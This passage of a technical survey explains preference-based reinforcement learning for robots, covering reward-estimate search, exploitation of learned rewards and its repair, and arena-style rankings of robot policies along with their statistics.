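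Information gain accounts for this difficulty only as well as the choice model predicts it. A model that overestimates how well the judge can see small differences will still lead to questions comparing 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues therefore let the judge answer "about equal", which reduced the number of wrong answers and sped up learning in their simulations. This answer is also informative, since it rules out weights that would make one of the runs clearly better.

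## Searching for better policies with the estimate

A robot may try dozens of policies between two questions to the judge. Nobody watches these trials, and the robot scores the policies with the return estimate instead. Akrour and colleagues note that all of this can happen on board, because the estimate uses only information the robot already has.

### The 2011 evolution strategy

The estimate is a function of the histogram, not of the 121 numbers in the policy network, so it gives no direction in which to change those numbers. Akrour and colleagues therefore use an evolution strategy, a search method that needs only a score for each candidate:

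1. The algorithm takes the best policy so far and creates seven variants by adding random Gaussian noise to its network weights.
2. The robot runs each variant, and the algorithm scores it.
3. If a variant scores higher than its parent, it becomes the new parent.
4. After ten rounds in the maze, or five in the two-robot task, the robot demonstrates the best policy found.

The search also adapts the variance of the noise, multiplying it by 1.5 after an improvement and dividing it by the fourth root of 1.5 after a failure. Four failures therefore cancel one success, so the step size settles where about one attempt in five succeeds.

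The score adds a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour to the estimate:

$$F(\mu) = J(\mu) + \alpha E(\mu), \qquad E(\mu) = \min_{u\,\in\,\text{archive}} \Delta(\mu,\mu_u)$$

The archive contains every policy that the robot has demonstrated, so E measures how much a candidate differs from the most similar of them. If a candidate visits a clusters that the archived policy does not, the archived policy visits b that the candidate does not, and both visit c, the difference is

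$$\Delta = \frac{a+b-c}{\sqrt{a+c}\,\sqrt{b+c}}$$

This is −1 if the two visit exactly the same clusters and at least 2 if they have none in common. The time spent in each cluster makes no difference.

The bonus is needed because unvisited clusters have a weight of zero. In the RiverSwim example, where the demonstrations reached states 2, 5 and 6, a policy that reaches a seventh state has the same estimate, 2, as one that stops at state 6. But the policy that reaches the seventh state has an E of −0.77 instead of −1, so any positive α puts it ahead.

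α can also be too large. A policy that never leaves state 1 has an estimate of 0 and an E of 0, because none of the demonstrations stopped there. If α is above about 2.6, this policy scores higher than the one that reaches state 7, and the robot shows the judge a run in which it stays in state 1. Akrour and colleagues' proof that the robot keeps making progress therefore requires α to be small enough.

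The algorithm adjusts α after each demonstration. It multiplies α by a constant k greater than 1 if the judge prefers the new policy, and divides it by k^(1/p) otherwise, so p failures cancel one success. The robot therefore explores more after a success and relies more on the estimate after a failure. The reasoning is the same as for the step size, where frequent success is a sign that the search can take more risk. However, a failure could also mean that the estimate is wrong, which would be a reason to rely on it less. Akrour and colleagues ran the method with and without the bonus on the small grid and found that the bonus played an important role.

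### Treating the weights as rewards

The evolution strategy gets one number from each run and ignores which actions led to it. An alternative is to treat the weight of each cluster as a reward for every time step spent there and let reinforcement learning find the actions that lead to well-rewarded states. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, do this with weights fitted to comparisons of runs. Their algorithm applies the current weights to every transition the robot has ever recorded and estimates Q(s,a), the expected future reward after action a in state s. It then updates the policy:

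$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\eta}$$

The designer limits how far the new policy may move from the old one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their distributions. This limit determines η. A tight limit makes η large, so even a high Q changes the policy only a little. In each round, the robot makes ten new runs and the judge (a program in the tests) answers one question.

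Reinforcement learning can reuse old runs, but it works best when the current state contains everything that matters for the future. The maze robot's sensors don't provide all of that information, because they give the same readings everywhere far from the walls. The evolution strategy avoids this problem by scoring whole runs.

The rewards also change during training. Akrour and colleagues explain that a cluster's weight measures how much the cluster contributes compared with the policies shown so far, so a cluster that looks valuable early on may lose its weight later. Neural reward models, such as the one in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, also change as new answers arrive. According to Wan and colleagues, a later method, PEBBLE, handles this by recalculating the rewards of all stored experience whenever the model changes.

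### Why the selected policy is overrated

Suppose seven candidate policies are equally good and their estimated returns have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. The search picks the candidate with the largest error, so it overestimates the return of its choice by 1.35s on average, even though the estimate for each candidate is right on average. With 70 candidates, the average overestimate is about 2.4s.

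Picking the policy with the highest estimate still helps when the candidates' true returns differ. If the true returns vary as much as the errors do, the highest of seven estimates is about 1.9s above the group's average. Half of that gap is real improvement, and the rest is error.

Variants of one parent have similar histograms and so similar errors, which reduces the inflation within a batch. Over many batches, however, the search moves toward higher estimates, whether or not the return also rises. In the four-step loop, the judge watches each selected policy, and the next fit can correct errors in the estimate. A reinforcement learning algorithm may train for thousands of runs without this correction.

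The search also tries behaviour unlike any in the comparisons. This is partly intended, because the judge has mostly seen poor policies, but the highest scores often go to behaviour that nobody has judged. The histogram method ignores unvisited clusters, though it can still overrate new mixtures of familiar ones. A neural network may give a high score to almost anything unfamiliar.

### A robot that learns to open the wrong drawer

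Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured what happens when a policy trains against a learned reward. The task was to open the middle drawer, and the reward came from Robometer, the video-based model that learns partly from comparisons of trajectories. They trained the policy five times in simulation, with 5,040 runs each time, and five more times with the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete. They then tested three policies of each kind on a real Franka arm, with 40 trials per policy:

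| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would think that training with Robometer had worked. Robometer's accuracy would not have made the developer suspicious either. It scored a random success by the starting policy above a random failure 85% of the time, because most failures were runs in which the robot achieved very little, and these were easy to recognise. When the failure was a run that opened the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

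Robometer gave average rewards of 0.64 to successes, 0.61 to wrong-drawer runs and 0.32 to all runs together. An ideal optimizer with a penalty on KL divergence multiplies the probability of each run by e^(r/β), where r is the run's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This is the same kind of update as in the 2016 algorithm. If the policy changes only a little, every outcome that scores above the average becomes more common, so a reward can correctly rank a failure slightly below success and still make that failure more common.

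Luo and colleagues turn this into a check before training. Somebody labels 120 to 512 runs of the starting policy and compares the average score of a particular failure with the average score of the runs it could replace. The check gave the right prediction in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. For example, they predicted which of three arrangements of blocks would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube. In that arrangement, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two they fell to zero. The check works only for failures that somebody thought to label.

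The score in the main experiment was Robometer's predicted probability of success, not a return estimate fitted to one judge's comparisons. But the same problem can occur with any estimate that gives a common kind of failure an above-average score.

### Repairing an exploited estimate

The most direct repair is to have the judge compare the policies that the search has just produced. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built their 2025 method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, around such comparisons. It starts with a reward that a person has written and adds a learned correction g:

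$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the current reward, and the judge compares its runs with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human examples. The algorithm then refits g to all the comparisons so far. At first, it penalizes corrections to any pair of runs that the written reward ranked correctly. When the written reward ranked a pair wrongly, the algorithm penalizes changes to the preferred run, so it mainly lowers the worse run's score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this design because exploited rewards are usually too high for some behaviour. In one test case, a reward for average traffic speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway's on-ramp so that no other cars could join.

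The experiments covered four simulated problems, with a program as the judge and three repetitions. In three of the problems, the method was significantly better than every competing method at some stage of training, and in the traffic problem it matched the best of them. With longer training on the repaired reward, performance stayed steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic problems. In the insulin problem it eventually got worse, so a repair that works for the policies the judge has compared may fail once the search goes beyond them.

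Another fix is to penalize a policy for moving away from known behaviour, which works well if that behaviour is already good. In these tests, the reference policies were mediocre, and staying close to them gave worse results than correcting the reward. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer runs became more common at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point, so a tighter limit on that distance would only have slowed the increase.

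A penalty for uncertainty is a third option. With a posterior over weights, or with several reward models trained separately, an algorithm can replace the average estimate by

$$\bar J(\mu) - k\,\sigma_J(\mu),$$

where σ_J is the spread of the estimates for that policy and k sets the size of the penalty. This is nearly the opposite of the 2011 bonus, which rewards unfamiliar behaviour. The bonus makes sense when the judge is about to watch the selected policy, because a mistake then costs one demonstration and improves the estimate. The penalty makes more sense when the robot will use the policy without anyone checking it. But it can't detect a mistake that all the models share. When Luo and colleagues trained against a different reward model, RoboReward-8B, wrong-drawer runs rose by 11.6 percentage points, about as much as with Robometer. Disagreement between the two models would probably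 not have revealed the problem.

Luo and colleagues' own fix removes the source of the undeserved score. After each simulated run, they put every object the instruction doesn't name back where it started, render the images again and have Robometer score the new images. A run that opened the wrong drawer then looks as if nothing had happened. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the real arm and succeeded in 18.3%. The fix needs a simulator but no labels, and it only addresses mistakes that involve moving the wrong object.

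### Fitted to segments, used step by step

Even an estimate that predicts the judge's answers well may be unreliable for single steps. If a segment of five steps has a total utility of 1, each step could be worth 0.2, or the first could be worth 3, the second −2 and the rest nothing. Both sets of values predict the same answer about that segment, but only the second would lead reinforcement learning to encourage the first action and discourage the second. Comparisons of many overlapping segments could show which is right, but a judge who answers a few hundred questions doesn't provide enough of them.

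Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid using the values of single steps. They fit an advantage function (regret with the sign reversed), add it up over each recorded segment τ, and train the policy to imitate every action in the segment with the same weight:

$$\text{weight}(\tau) = e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$$

A small λ concentrates training on a few excellent segments, while a large one gives bad segments almost as much influence as good ones. λ was set so that about 10% of the segments effectively count.

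They compared this with weighting each step separately on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm. The data came from four policies of different quality, and a program compared segments of 64 steps. The table gives average success rates, with ranges where they tried two types of network:

| Comparisons | Imitating all the data | Weights for single steps | Weights for whole segments |
|---|---|---|---|
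| 50 | 46% | 40–44% | 51–52% |
| 500 | 57% | 63–67% | 78% |

With 50 comparisons, the step-by-step version did worse than ignoring the comparisons. Another test kept the fitted function the same and changed only the length of the segments used to update the policy. Shortening them from 64 steps to 8 reduced the success rate from 78% to 64%, so the problem lies in how the algorithm uses the estimate.

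Ten people also made 50 comparisons each for two of the tasks. Policies trained on their answers opened a door 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the best competing method. On the other task, pressing a button, the methods' results were too close to show which was better.

The test data somewhat favoured weighting whole segments, because each segment came from a single policy and so was fairly consistent in quality. If a robot does something clever and something clumsy within one segment, PAWS gives both the same weight. PAWS also only reweights recorded behaviour, which protects it from strange policies with undeserved scores but limits how far it can improve on the data. The 2011 search fits the estimate to whole runs and uses it on whole runs, so it has no mismatch between the two, but it needs far more trials.

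### Training real robots from comparisons

Freeform Preference Learning, in which judges name their own criteria, uses the estimate differently. Torne and colleagues train the policy to imitate all the recorded runs, good and bad, with each run's estimated scores as part of its input. They then get good behaviour by giving the policy high scores as input. Between rounds, the robot makes new runs and the judges compare those too. The four tasks on the real arm, where the method had its 38-point lead, each used 239 to 325 compared pairs.

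One simulated test by Torne and colleagues suggests that how an algorithm uses an estimate can matter as much as how it fits one. They kept the same kind of multi-criteria reward model but averaged its scores and used them as weights for imitation, roughly as PAWS does. On a task where a robot puts two objects into boxes, this version succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 84% for the full method. Asking a policy for scores far above any in the data is risky because such requests are unlike those it was trained on. Torne and colleagues therefore express the scores relative to the average and spread of the recorded runs.

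*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with far fewer human answers. A Sawyer arm learned to lift a banana from 5 human comparisons and to open a drawer from 10. A program guessed the answers for another 2,000 pairs in the banana task and 3,000 in the drawer task. The policies did better than those trained on the human answers alone, but each success rate comes from only ten attempts, too few to reliably distinguish a policy that succeeds half the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time.

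Some methods update the policy from comparisons without fitting a return estimate first. In Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, a person watches a Franka arm practise and takes over when something is about to go wrong. The algorithm treats each takeover as a comparison, in which the person prefers their own action a_p to the action a_w that the policy had proposed. It then reduces

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a-a_p\rVert - \lVert a-a_w\rVert\big),$$

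which moves the policy's action a towards the person's and away from the rejected one. The learned factor β(s) is large where the person's action still appears to lead to a better outcome than the policy's. The number of comparisons depends on how often the person steps in, which became less frequent as training went on.

Without human help, the trained robot pressed a bell in 100% of trials, pushed a ball to its target in 70% and moved a sandbag in 68%. The best competing methods reached 100%, 46% and 66%, so the advantage was clear only on the ball task. The method also relies on a separate reward from a classifier that recognises when the task is complete. When Mo and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning that uses this reward, success on the bell task fell to 34%. A person who steps in to prevent mistakes teaches the robot a lot about what to avoid, but not necessarily enough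 about how to finish the task.

Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, use comparisons of whole runs and no reward at all, though only in simulation. Their method builds on direct preference optimization, which was developed for language models. If a policy maximises Q with a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference policy, then

$$Q(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} + \text{a term that depends only on } s$$

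The algorithm can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and adjust the policy directly, making actions from preferred runs more probable and actions from the other runs less probable. On a task where the robot could pass obstacles on either side, the share of runs that took the preferred side rose from 20% to 88%. It still reached 84% when 30% of the answers were reversed, although Vatsa and colleagues had set the method's error tolerance to match the number of reversed answers. On a sorting task, the share rose only from 23% to 38%. The method assumes that each step of the preferred run is probably better than the matching step of the other run, which is an even stronger assumption about single steps than the one PAWS avoids.

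Direct methods may also need more comparisons. Taranovic and colleagues tested one, contrastive preference learning, which averaged 43% with 50 comparisons, slightly below plain imitation, and 68% with 500, ten points below PAWS.

Without a separate estimate, the robot can't filter out poor candidates before the judge sees them. That filtering accounted for most of the demonstrations the 2011 method saved in the maze. Developers also can't check in advance which failures would get high scores. The formula for Q contains an implicit score, but that score is tied to one policy network and one reference policy. Akrour and colleagues' estimate depends only on the robot's log, so it can score a policy with a different network, or help train one.

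## Ranking general-purpose robot policies across tasks and laboratories

People can also compare finished policies to find out which is best. Here the policies are general-purpose: they take camera images and a written instruction, such as "close the drawer", and output motor commands. With only a handful of policies, each can have its own score, without a behavioural representation. The difficulty is that a policy's return is now an average over tasks and places as well as runs, and somebody has to choose the tasks.

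Laboratories usually test general-purpose robot policies on a short, fixed list of tasks. The list is short because it is hard to recreate the same scene, lighting and camera angle many times, and harder still in another building. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let judges at seven academic institutions choose their own tasks and required only that conditions stay the same within each comparison.

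### How a comparison works

Every laboratory uses the same equipment, a Franka arm with a gripper and several cameras on a movable desk. A comparison has six steps:

1. The judge asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and gives the judge only their network addresses, not their names.
2. The judge arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
3. The robot runs policy A until it finishes the task or time runs out.
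4. The judge restores the scene as closely as possible, and the robot runs policy B.
5. The judge gives each run a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better policy and writes down the reason.
6. The server stores the answers and recordings and combines them with everyone else's into a ranking.

The study included every public policy that worked on this equipment in new surroundings without further training, seven in total. They differed mainly in how they encode motor commands. The policies' names were hidden from the judges, which matters because the judges had co-written the paper and one of them had led the work on FAST, the encoding that the top-ranked policy uses.

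### Why plain Bradley–Terry struggles

The plain Bradley–Terry model assumes that A's chance of beating B is the same in every comparison. Atreya and colleagues point out that some tasks are so easy or so hard that comparing policies on them shows almost nothing about which is better. Suppose A wins 80% of comparisons on tasks of medium difficulty, but judges choose roughly at random when both policies fail completely. If both fail completely on half the tasks and the rest are of medium difficulty, A wins only 65% overall, and its estimated lead in log-odds falls from 1.39 to 0.62. The policies would therefore look more alike at a laboratory that favors hard tasks.

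Specialised policies cause a worse problem, because the mix of tasks can change which policy ranks higher. Suppose policy A beats policy B in 90% of comparisons that involve cloth and 40% of all others. If 10% of the tasks involve cloth, A wins 45% overall and ranks below B. If 30% involve cloth, A wins 55% and ranks above B, although neither policy has changed.

### The task-aware model

To account for this, Atreya and colleagues assume that each comparison belongs to one of T hidden kinds of task, which they call buckets. Policy A has an overall score θ_A and an offset ψ_{A,t}, which describes how much better or worse it does on tasks in bucket t. These tasks have difficulty τ_t. The policy's chance of solving one of them is

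$$q_{A,t} = \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t),$$

where σ is the logistic function. The model treats a preference for A as a case where A solves the task and B doesn't:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nu_t\, q_{A,t}\,(1-q_{B,t})$$

Here ν_t is the share of comparisons that belong to bucket t.

The probabilities of preferring A and of preferring B don't add up to 1. Within a bucket, the remainder is

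$$q_A q_B + (1-q_A)(1-q_B),$$

which is the chance that both policies solve the task or neither does. The table shows how large this can be for two policies whose scores differ by ln 4, with no offsets. The last column gives the probability of a tie from the version of the model that allows ties, with its tie parameter at the starting value of 0.5.

| Task | A solves it | B solves it | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Remainder | Tie, by the printed formula |
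|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 90% | 10% | 2% | 88% | 5% |
| Medium | 80% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Hard | 17% | 5% | 17% | 4% | 79% | 8% |

That version sets the probability of a tie to

$$2\,\nu_{\text{tie}}\sqrt{q_A(1-q_A)\,q_B(1-q_B)},$$

with ν_tie between 0 and 1. The result is always smaller than the remainder, so the three possible answers together have a probability below 1, as low as 17% for the easy task. The formula also makes ties most likely on medium tasks, although ties should be most common when both policies succeed easily or both fail.

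In every row, the judge is four times as likely to prefer A as to prefer B. Difficulty changes how often the judge picks a winner, but not the odds between A and B. If we rescale the three printed probabilities to add up to 1, difficulty cancels within each bucket, leaving only Davidson's tie model with the offsets added to the scores. Any real advantage over the plain model would then have to come from the offsets.

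### Fitting with hidden buckets

Nobody tells the algorithm which bucket a comparison belongs to. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the buckets and fitting the scores:

1. It starts with small random scores and difficulties, offsets of zero and equal bucket shares.
2. For each comparison n with answer y_n, it calculates the probability that the comparison belongs to bucket t:

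$$\gamma_{n,t} = \frac{\nu_t\,P(y_n\mid t)}{\sum_u \nu_u\,P(y_n\mid u)}$$

3. It adjusts the scores, offsets and difficulties with Newton steps of limited size. Each comparison counts towards each bucket in proportion to γ. A penalty keeps the scores and offsets small.
4. It sets each bucket's share to the average of γ over all comparisons, then returns to step 2 until the scores settle.

The method needs no information about the tasks, which Atreya and colleagues present as an advantage, but this also limits what it can learn. Two comparisons of the same policies with the same answer always get the same γ, even if one involved a drawer and the other a towel. Seven policies form 21 pairs, each with three possible answers, so the algorithm has only 63 counts to work with. With the default 60 buckets, the model has about 550 parameters. The penalty and the random start must therefore determine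 many of them, and the buckets needn't correspond to recognisable kinds of task.

### Results for seven policies

The study collected 612 comparisons. To check the rankings, the judges also ran the other five policies on the same task after each comparison and scored their progress. That made 612 × 7 = 4,284 runs, and each policy's average progress over these runs served as the reference ranking.

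Atreya and colleagues compared several ways of scoring policies from the arena's data against a conventional test, which ran each policy 44 times on 17 fixed tasks. They measured agreement first by the ordinary correlation between a method's scores and the test scores. They also used mean maximum rank violation, which considers the pairs of policies that the method ranks in the wrong order. It takes the largest difference in test scores among the pairs that include a given policy, then averages these differences over all policies. A lower value means better agreement.

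| Method | Correlation with reference | Rank violation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional test | 0.69 | 13 |
| Elo, updating scores after each comparison | 0.90 | 5.7 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.97 | 2.7 |
| Task-aware model | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| Average progress in the compared runs | 0.98 | 1.1 |

The arena did much better than the conventional test whichever method was used, but the task-aware model's advantage over plain Bradley–Terry was small. In a ranking of seven policies, swapping two neighbours about 3 points apart is enough to change the rank violation by 0.9.

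The correlations are also less impressive than they look, because one policy was far worse than the rest. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports average progress scores of roughly 46, 43, 43, 42, 40, 35 and 5 for the same seven policies on RoboArena. Scoring the first six policies equally and the last one lower would give a correlation of 0.97 with these averages. The rank violation is more revealing, because even reversing the order of the first six would produce a violation of only about 7. If the averages in the original study were similar, the conventional test must have made the serious mistake of ranking the worst policy above at least one of the others.

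When Atreya and colleagues fitted the task-aware model to random subsets of the data, about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking, and more comparisons improved it. With 100 comparisons, each policy appears in about 29. That is plenty to identify a policy that hardly ever works, but it is much weaker evidence for ranking policies that are a point or two apart.

### Is the reference ranking fair?

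The reference comes from the arena's own tasks, scenes and judges, which favours the arena. If the policies rank differently on the 17 conventional tasks, the table treats the difference as an error in the conventional test, even though the conventional ranking could be correct for those tasks.

The reference also includes the arena's own runs, which make up two of the seven runs on each task, or 29% of the reference data. This overlap particularly helps the method that averages progress scores, because the reference is computed from the same scores. The method's lower rank violation is poor evidence that progress scores are better than preferences. The judges didn't know which two policies they were comparing, but Atreya and colleagues don't say whether they also hid the policy names for the other five runs.

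Still, people want general-purpose policies to work on many tasks in many places, and the arena's hundreds of instructions across dozens of scenes represent that aim better than 17 tasks do. A fairer test would fit the ranking to comparisons from some laboratories and check it against runs at others, on tasks that different judges chose.

### When progress is equal but preferences aren't

In 11% of the comparisons, the judge's preference didn't match the progress scores. The judge either gave both runs the same score but still preferred one, or preferred the run with the lower score.

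The written reasons explain some of these cases. In one comparison, both policies completed the task, but one was sluggish. In another, both closed a drawer most of the way, and the judge preferred the policy that went straight for the drawer over the one that got distracted by plastic food. In a third, both robots picked up a cup they should have pushed, and the judge preferred the one that then returned to its starting pose, while the other kept grabbing the cup.

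Some judges also seem to have discounted luck. When two policies got the same score, one judge preferred the policy with decisive movements because the other had solved the task "by chance after multiple attempts". This resembles judging by regret, where a lucky outcome doesn't make up for poor decisions, and such judgments may predict later runs better than progress alone.

Preferences therefore contain information that progress scores miss. But the reference ranking can't show whether this information improves a ranking, because that reference is based entirely on progress scores. If judges consistently preferred a smoother policy with slightly lower progress, their ranking would count as wrong in this study. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of ranking.

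### Judging videos of simulated scenes

RoboArena needs a person at every robot to arrange objects and step in if something goes wrong. In RobotArena ∞, Jangir and colleagues keep the human judgement but move the robot into simulation. Their software builds a simulated copy of a scene from a video of a real robot. It estimates the camera's position, turns each object into a three-dimensional model, fills in the background behind the objects, and adjusts the simulated motors until the arm moves as it did in the video.

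Policies trained on real robots then act in the copy. Online workers watch videos of two policies given the same instruction and starting conditions, and choose the better one or declare a tie. They must also explain their choice, which Jangir and colleagues found made the answers more accurate. The benchmark has more than 8,500 such judgements on six policies. Its ranking leaves out the ties, so it doesn't reflect how often two policies looked equally good.

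Simulation allows controlled changes that are difficult in RoboArena, where judges usually change many things at once. Jangir and colleagues replaced backgrounds, shifted colours and moved objects. The policies did worse after these changes, but their ranking stayed consistent.

A consistent order across these conditions doesn't show that the same order would hold on real robots, because all the copies come from the same reconstruction process and share its errors. Comparisons of other simulated benchmarks with RoboArena are more informative. NVIDIA's leaderboard for RoboLab ranks π0-FAST above π0, and π0 above the PaliGemma policy that encodes actions in simple bins. RoboArena ranks them in the same order, and NVIDIA describes the overall correlation as strong. In *MESA* (2026), the strongest policies were also the strongest in RoboArena, but two in the middle swapped places. This is weaker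 evidence, because *MESA* retrained the policies on its own simulated data. *MESA* also tested the versions trained on real robots, but their success rates were too low for a reliable ranking.

Simulation therefore seems able to separate strong policies from weak ones, but its ranking of similar policies is less certain. These results also give some support to RoboArena's ranking, since they come from tasks that its judges didn't choose.

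### Modelling success directly

In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the arena to four kinds of robot and 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. They hired up to 30 full-time operators, who made 5,699 blinded comparisons, each on a different task, between 17 September and 28 October 2026.

Their model also gives each policy a score and each task a difficulty, but it uses whether each run succeeded instead of which one the judge preferred:

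$$P(\text{policy } p \text{ solves task } t) = \sigma(\theta_p - \beta_t)$$

If both policies succeed, the task was probably easy, and if both fail, it was probably hard. RoboArena's formula doesn't distinguish these cases. Two runs give little information about a task's difficulty β_t, so the model also uses the operator's rating of the task from 1 to 10. Tasks with higher ratings start with higher expected difficulty, and the results can then change each task's estimate. One weakness is that the operator gives the rating as part of the feedback on the comparison, so seeing both policies fail could make the task seem harder.

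Task difficulty again cancels out of the odds that only A succeeds rather than only B. The order of two policies therefore depends mainly on tasks that just one of them completes. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 but 0.4% on hard tasks, rated 9 or 10. At 0.4%, fewer than one comparison in a hundred would have exactly one success. A judge can still tell which failed attempt was better, so preferences are worth collecting even when success is easy to record.

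The results also show that a policy's performance can vary widely by task and robot, which a single score doesn't capture. Nguyen and colleagues trained five policies on the same 100 human demonstrations per task and ran each policy 25 times per task. On the Franka arm, one policy opened a drawer every time but never put a marker in a holder. Another never opened the drawer but put the marker in the holder 88% of the time. The rankings after this training agreed only weakly across robots, with a coefficient of 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings. In the comparisons without task-specific training, GPT-6 Astra ranked highest on the Franka arm, but Claude Opus 5.5 ranked highest on two other robots.

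### The RoboArena leaderboard in 2026

RoboArena has kept growing since the original study. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 runs as of 17 July 2026. According to Badithela and colleagues, the public leaderboard uses Bradley–Terry with Davidson's treatment of ties rather than the task-aware model.

*Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes a family of NVIDIA models, gives the top of the leaderboard on 30 May 2026:

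| Policy | Comparisons | Score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 20 | 1,870 | 122 |
| Spirit v1.6 | 157 | 1,785 | 43 |
| DreamZero X | 211 | 1,732 | 38 |
| WALL-OSS | 48 | 1,657 | 66 |

With only 20 comparisons, first place was uncertain. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, there was about a one in four chance that Spirit v1.6 was actually better than Cosmos3-Nano-Policy.

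Four days later, Spirit v1.6 had overtaken Cosmos3-Nano-Policy. *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) reports scores of 1,924 for Spirit, 1,881 for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and 1,763 for DreamZero. Spirit's score had risen by 139 points, more than three times its stated standard deviation. A shift in the whole scale can't explain most of this rise, because the score of Cosmos3-Nano-Policy rose by only 11 points. Either the stated uncertainty was too small or something other than chance had changed, such as which comparisons the leaderboard counted.

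### Careless judges, hostile judges and tuned policies

Judges who answer at random mainly make policies look more alike. If 20% of answers are random, a policy that should win 70% of its comparisons wins 66%. The ranking usually stays the same, because the server assigns policies at random and careless answers don't favour any particular policy.

A hostile judge can distort scores more, especially for policies with few comparisons. Suppose a policy wins 14 of 20 comparisons against equally good opponents, which puts it 147 points above them. If a judge falsely reports three of its losses as wins, its lead grows to 301 points. With 157 comparisons and about the same win rate, three false answers would add only 16 points. Hiding the policies' names makes this harder, but a judge who knows a policy well may recognise how it moves. Atreya and colleagues say they haven't tested how well the arena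 resists deliberately misleading answers.

Judges can also influence a ranking by leaving answers out. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a blog post by an organiser of an earlier robotics competition, reports that some teams volunteered as judges but often didn't complete all their assigned comparisons. RoboArena's leaderboard now marks policies with few comparisons. Missing answers bias a ranking only if they are related to the results. For example, if half of its losses went unrecorded, a policy that wins 50% of the time would appear to win 67%, a difference of about 120 points.

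In RoboArena, a team of developers earns a credit for one comparison of its own policy with another for every comparison it runs. This attracts judges without paying them, but many of them have an interest in the ranking. RoboColosseum partly avoids this conflict of interest by hiring its operators.

Even with honest judges, a developer could tune a policy to win comparisons without making it more useful. Judges wrote that they liked quick, confident movements and a tidy return to the starting pose, so a developer could train for those. A developer could also fit a reward to the thousands of preferences in the public data and train a policy to maximize it, though the training might exploit errors in the estimated reward, as any other search might. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge the danger but consider it less likely while robot policies still fail so often.

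Developers also run their policies on their own servers, which lets companies compete without releasing their models. But those servers receive the camera images and instructions from every test, so a developer could collect them and train on the kinds of task judges tend to choose. NVIDIA prevents this in RoboLab by having its own staff run all the tests, though that limits the number of policies it can include.

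## How many comparisons are needed and how far the estimate can be trusted

If one policy wins 60 of its 100 comparisons with another, the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 50.4% to 69.6%. That is just enough to conclude that it wins more often than it loses. At a win rate of 55%, it takes about 400 comparisons to get that far. The standard error of an observed win rate p after n comparisons is

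$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. For closely matched policies, the number of comparisons needed is therefore about 1 divided by the square of the distance between the win rate and one half.

Even so, 100 comparisons are a gamble. If the true win rate is 60%, the observed rate will be lower than that about half the time, and the interval will then usually include one half. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about twice as many comparisons:

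| Win rate | Comparisons for the interval to exclude one half | Comparisons for an 80% chance of this |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 47 |
| 60% | 92 | 194 |
| 55% | 380 | 780 |
| 52% | 2,400 | 4,900 |

These numbers count only decisive answers. If the judge calls a third of the pairs a tie, they all rise by half.

### Pooling evidence across pairs

The original RoboArena study by Atreya and colleagues had 612 comparisons of seven policies, or about 29 for each of the 21 pairs. Taken alone, 29 comparisons show a difference between two policies only if one wins at least 20 of them.

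A Bradley–Terry model fits all the pairs together, so comparisons of A with C and of C with B also provide evidence about A against B. This indirect route combines the noise of two sets of comparisons, so it gives half as much information as comparing A and B directly. With seven policies, A and B have five such routes, each equivalent to about 14.6 direct comparisons. Adding the 29 direct comparisons gives a total of about 102, roughly enough to detect a 60% win rate.

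More generally, if M policies are about equally good and the judge compares each pair m times, the variance of the estimated score difference between two policies is 4/m from their direct comparisons alone and 8/(Mm) from the shared model. Using the shared model therefore gives the same precision as collecting M/2 times as many direct comparisons.

The gain is smaller if one policy is much worse than the others. If every other policy beats G 97% of the time, the route through G is worth fewer than two comparisons, because both results are almost certain in advance. The total then drops from 102 to about 89.

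The gain also depends on the model being right, which requires log-odds to add up along every route and all pairs to face a similar mix of tasks. Otherwise, more comparisons reduce the noise but not the error from the model. The comparisons also have to be independent. Ten comparisons in one scene with a badly placed camera contain less information than ten in different scenes.

### Where small samples break the fit

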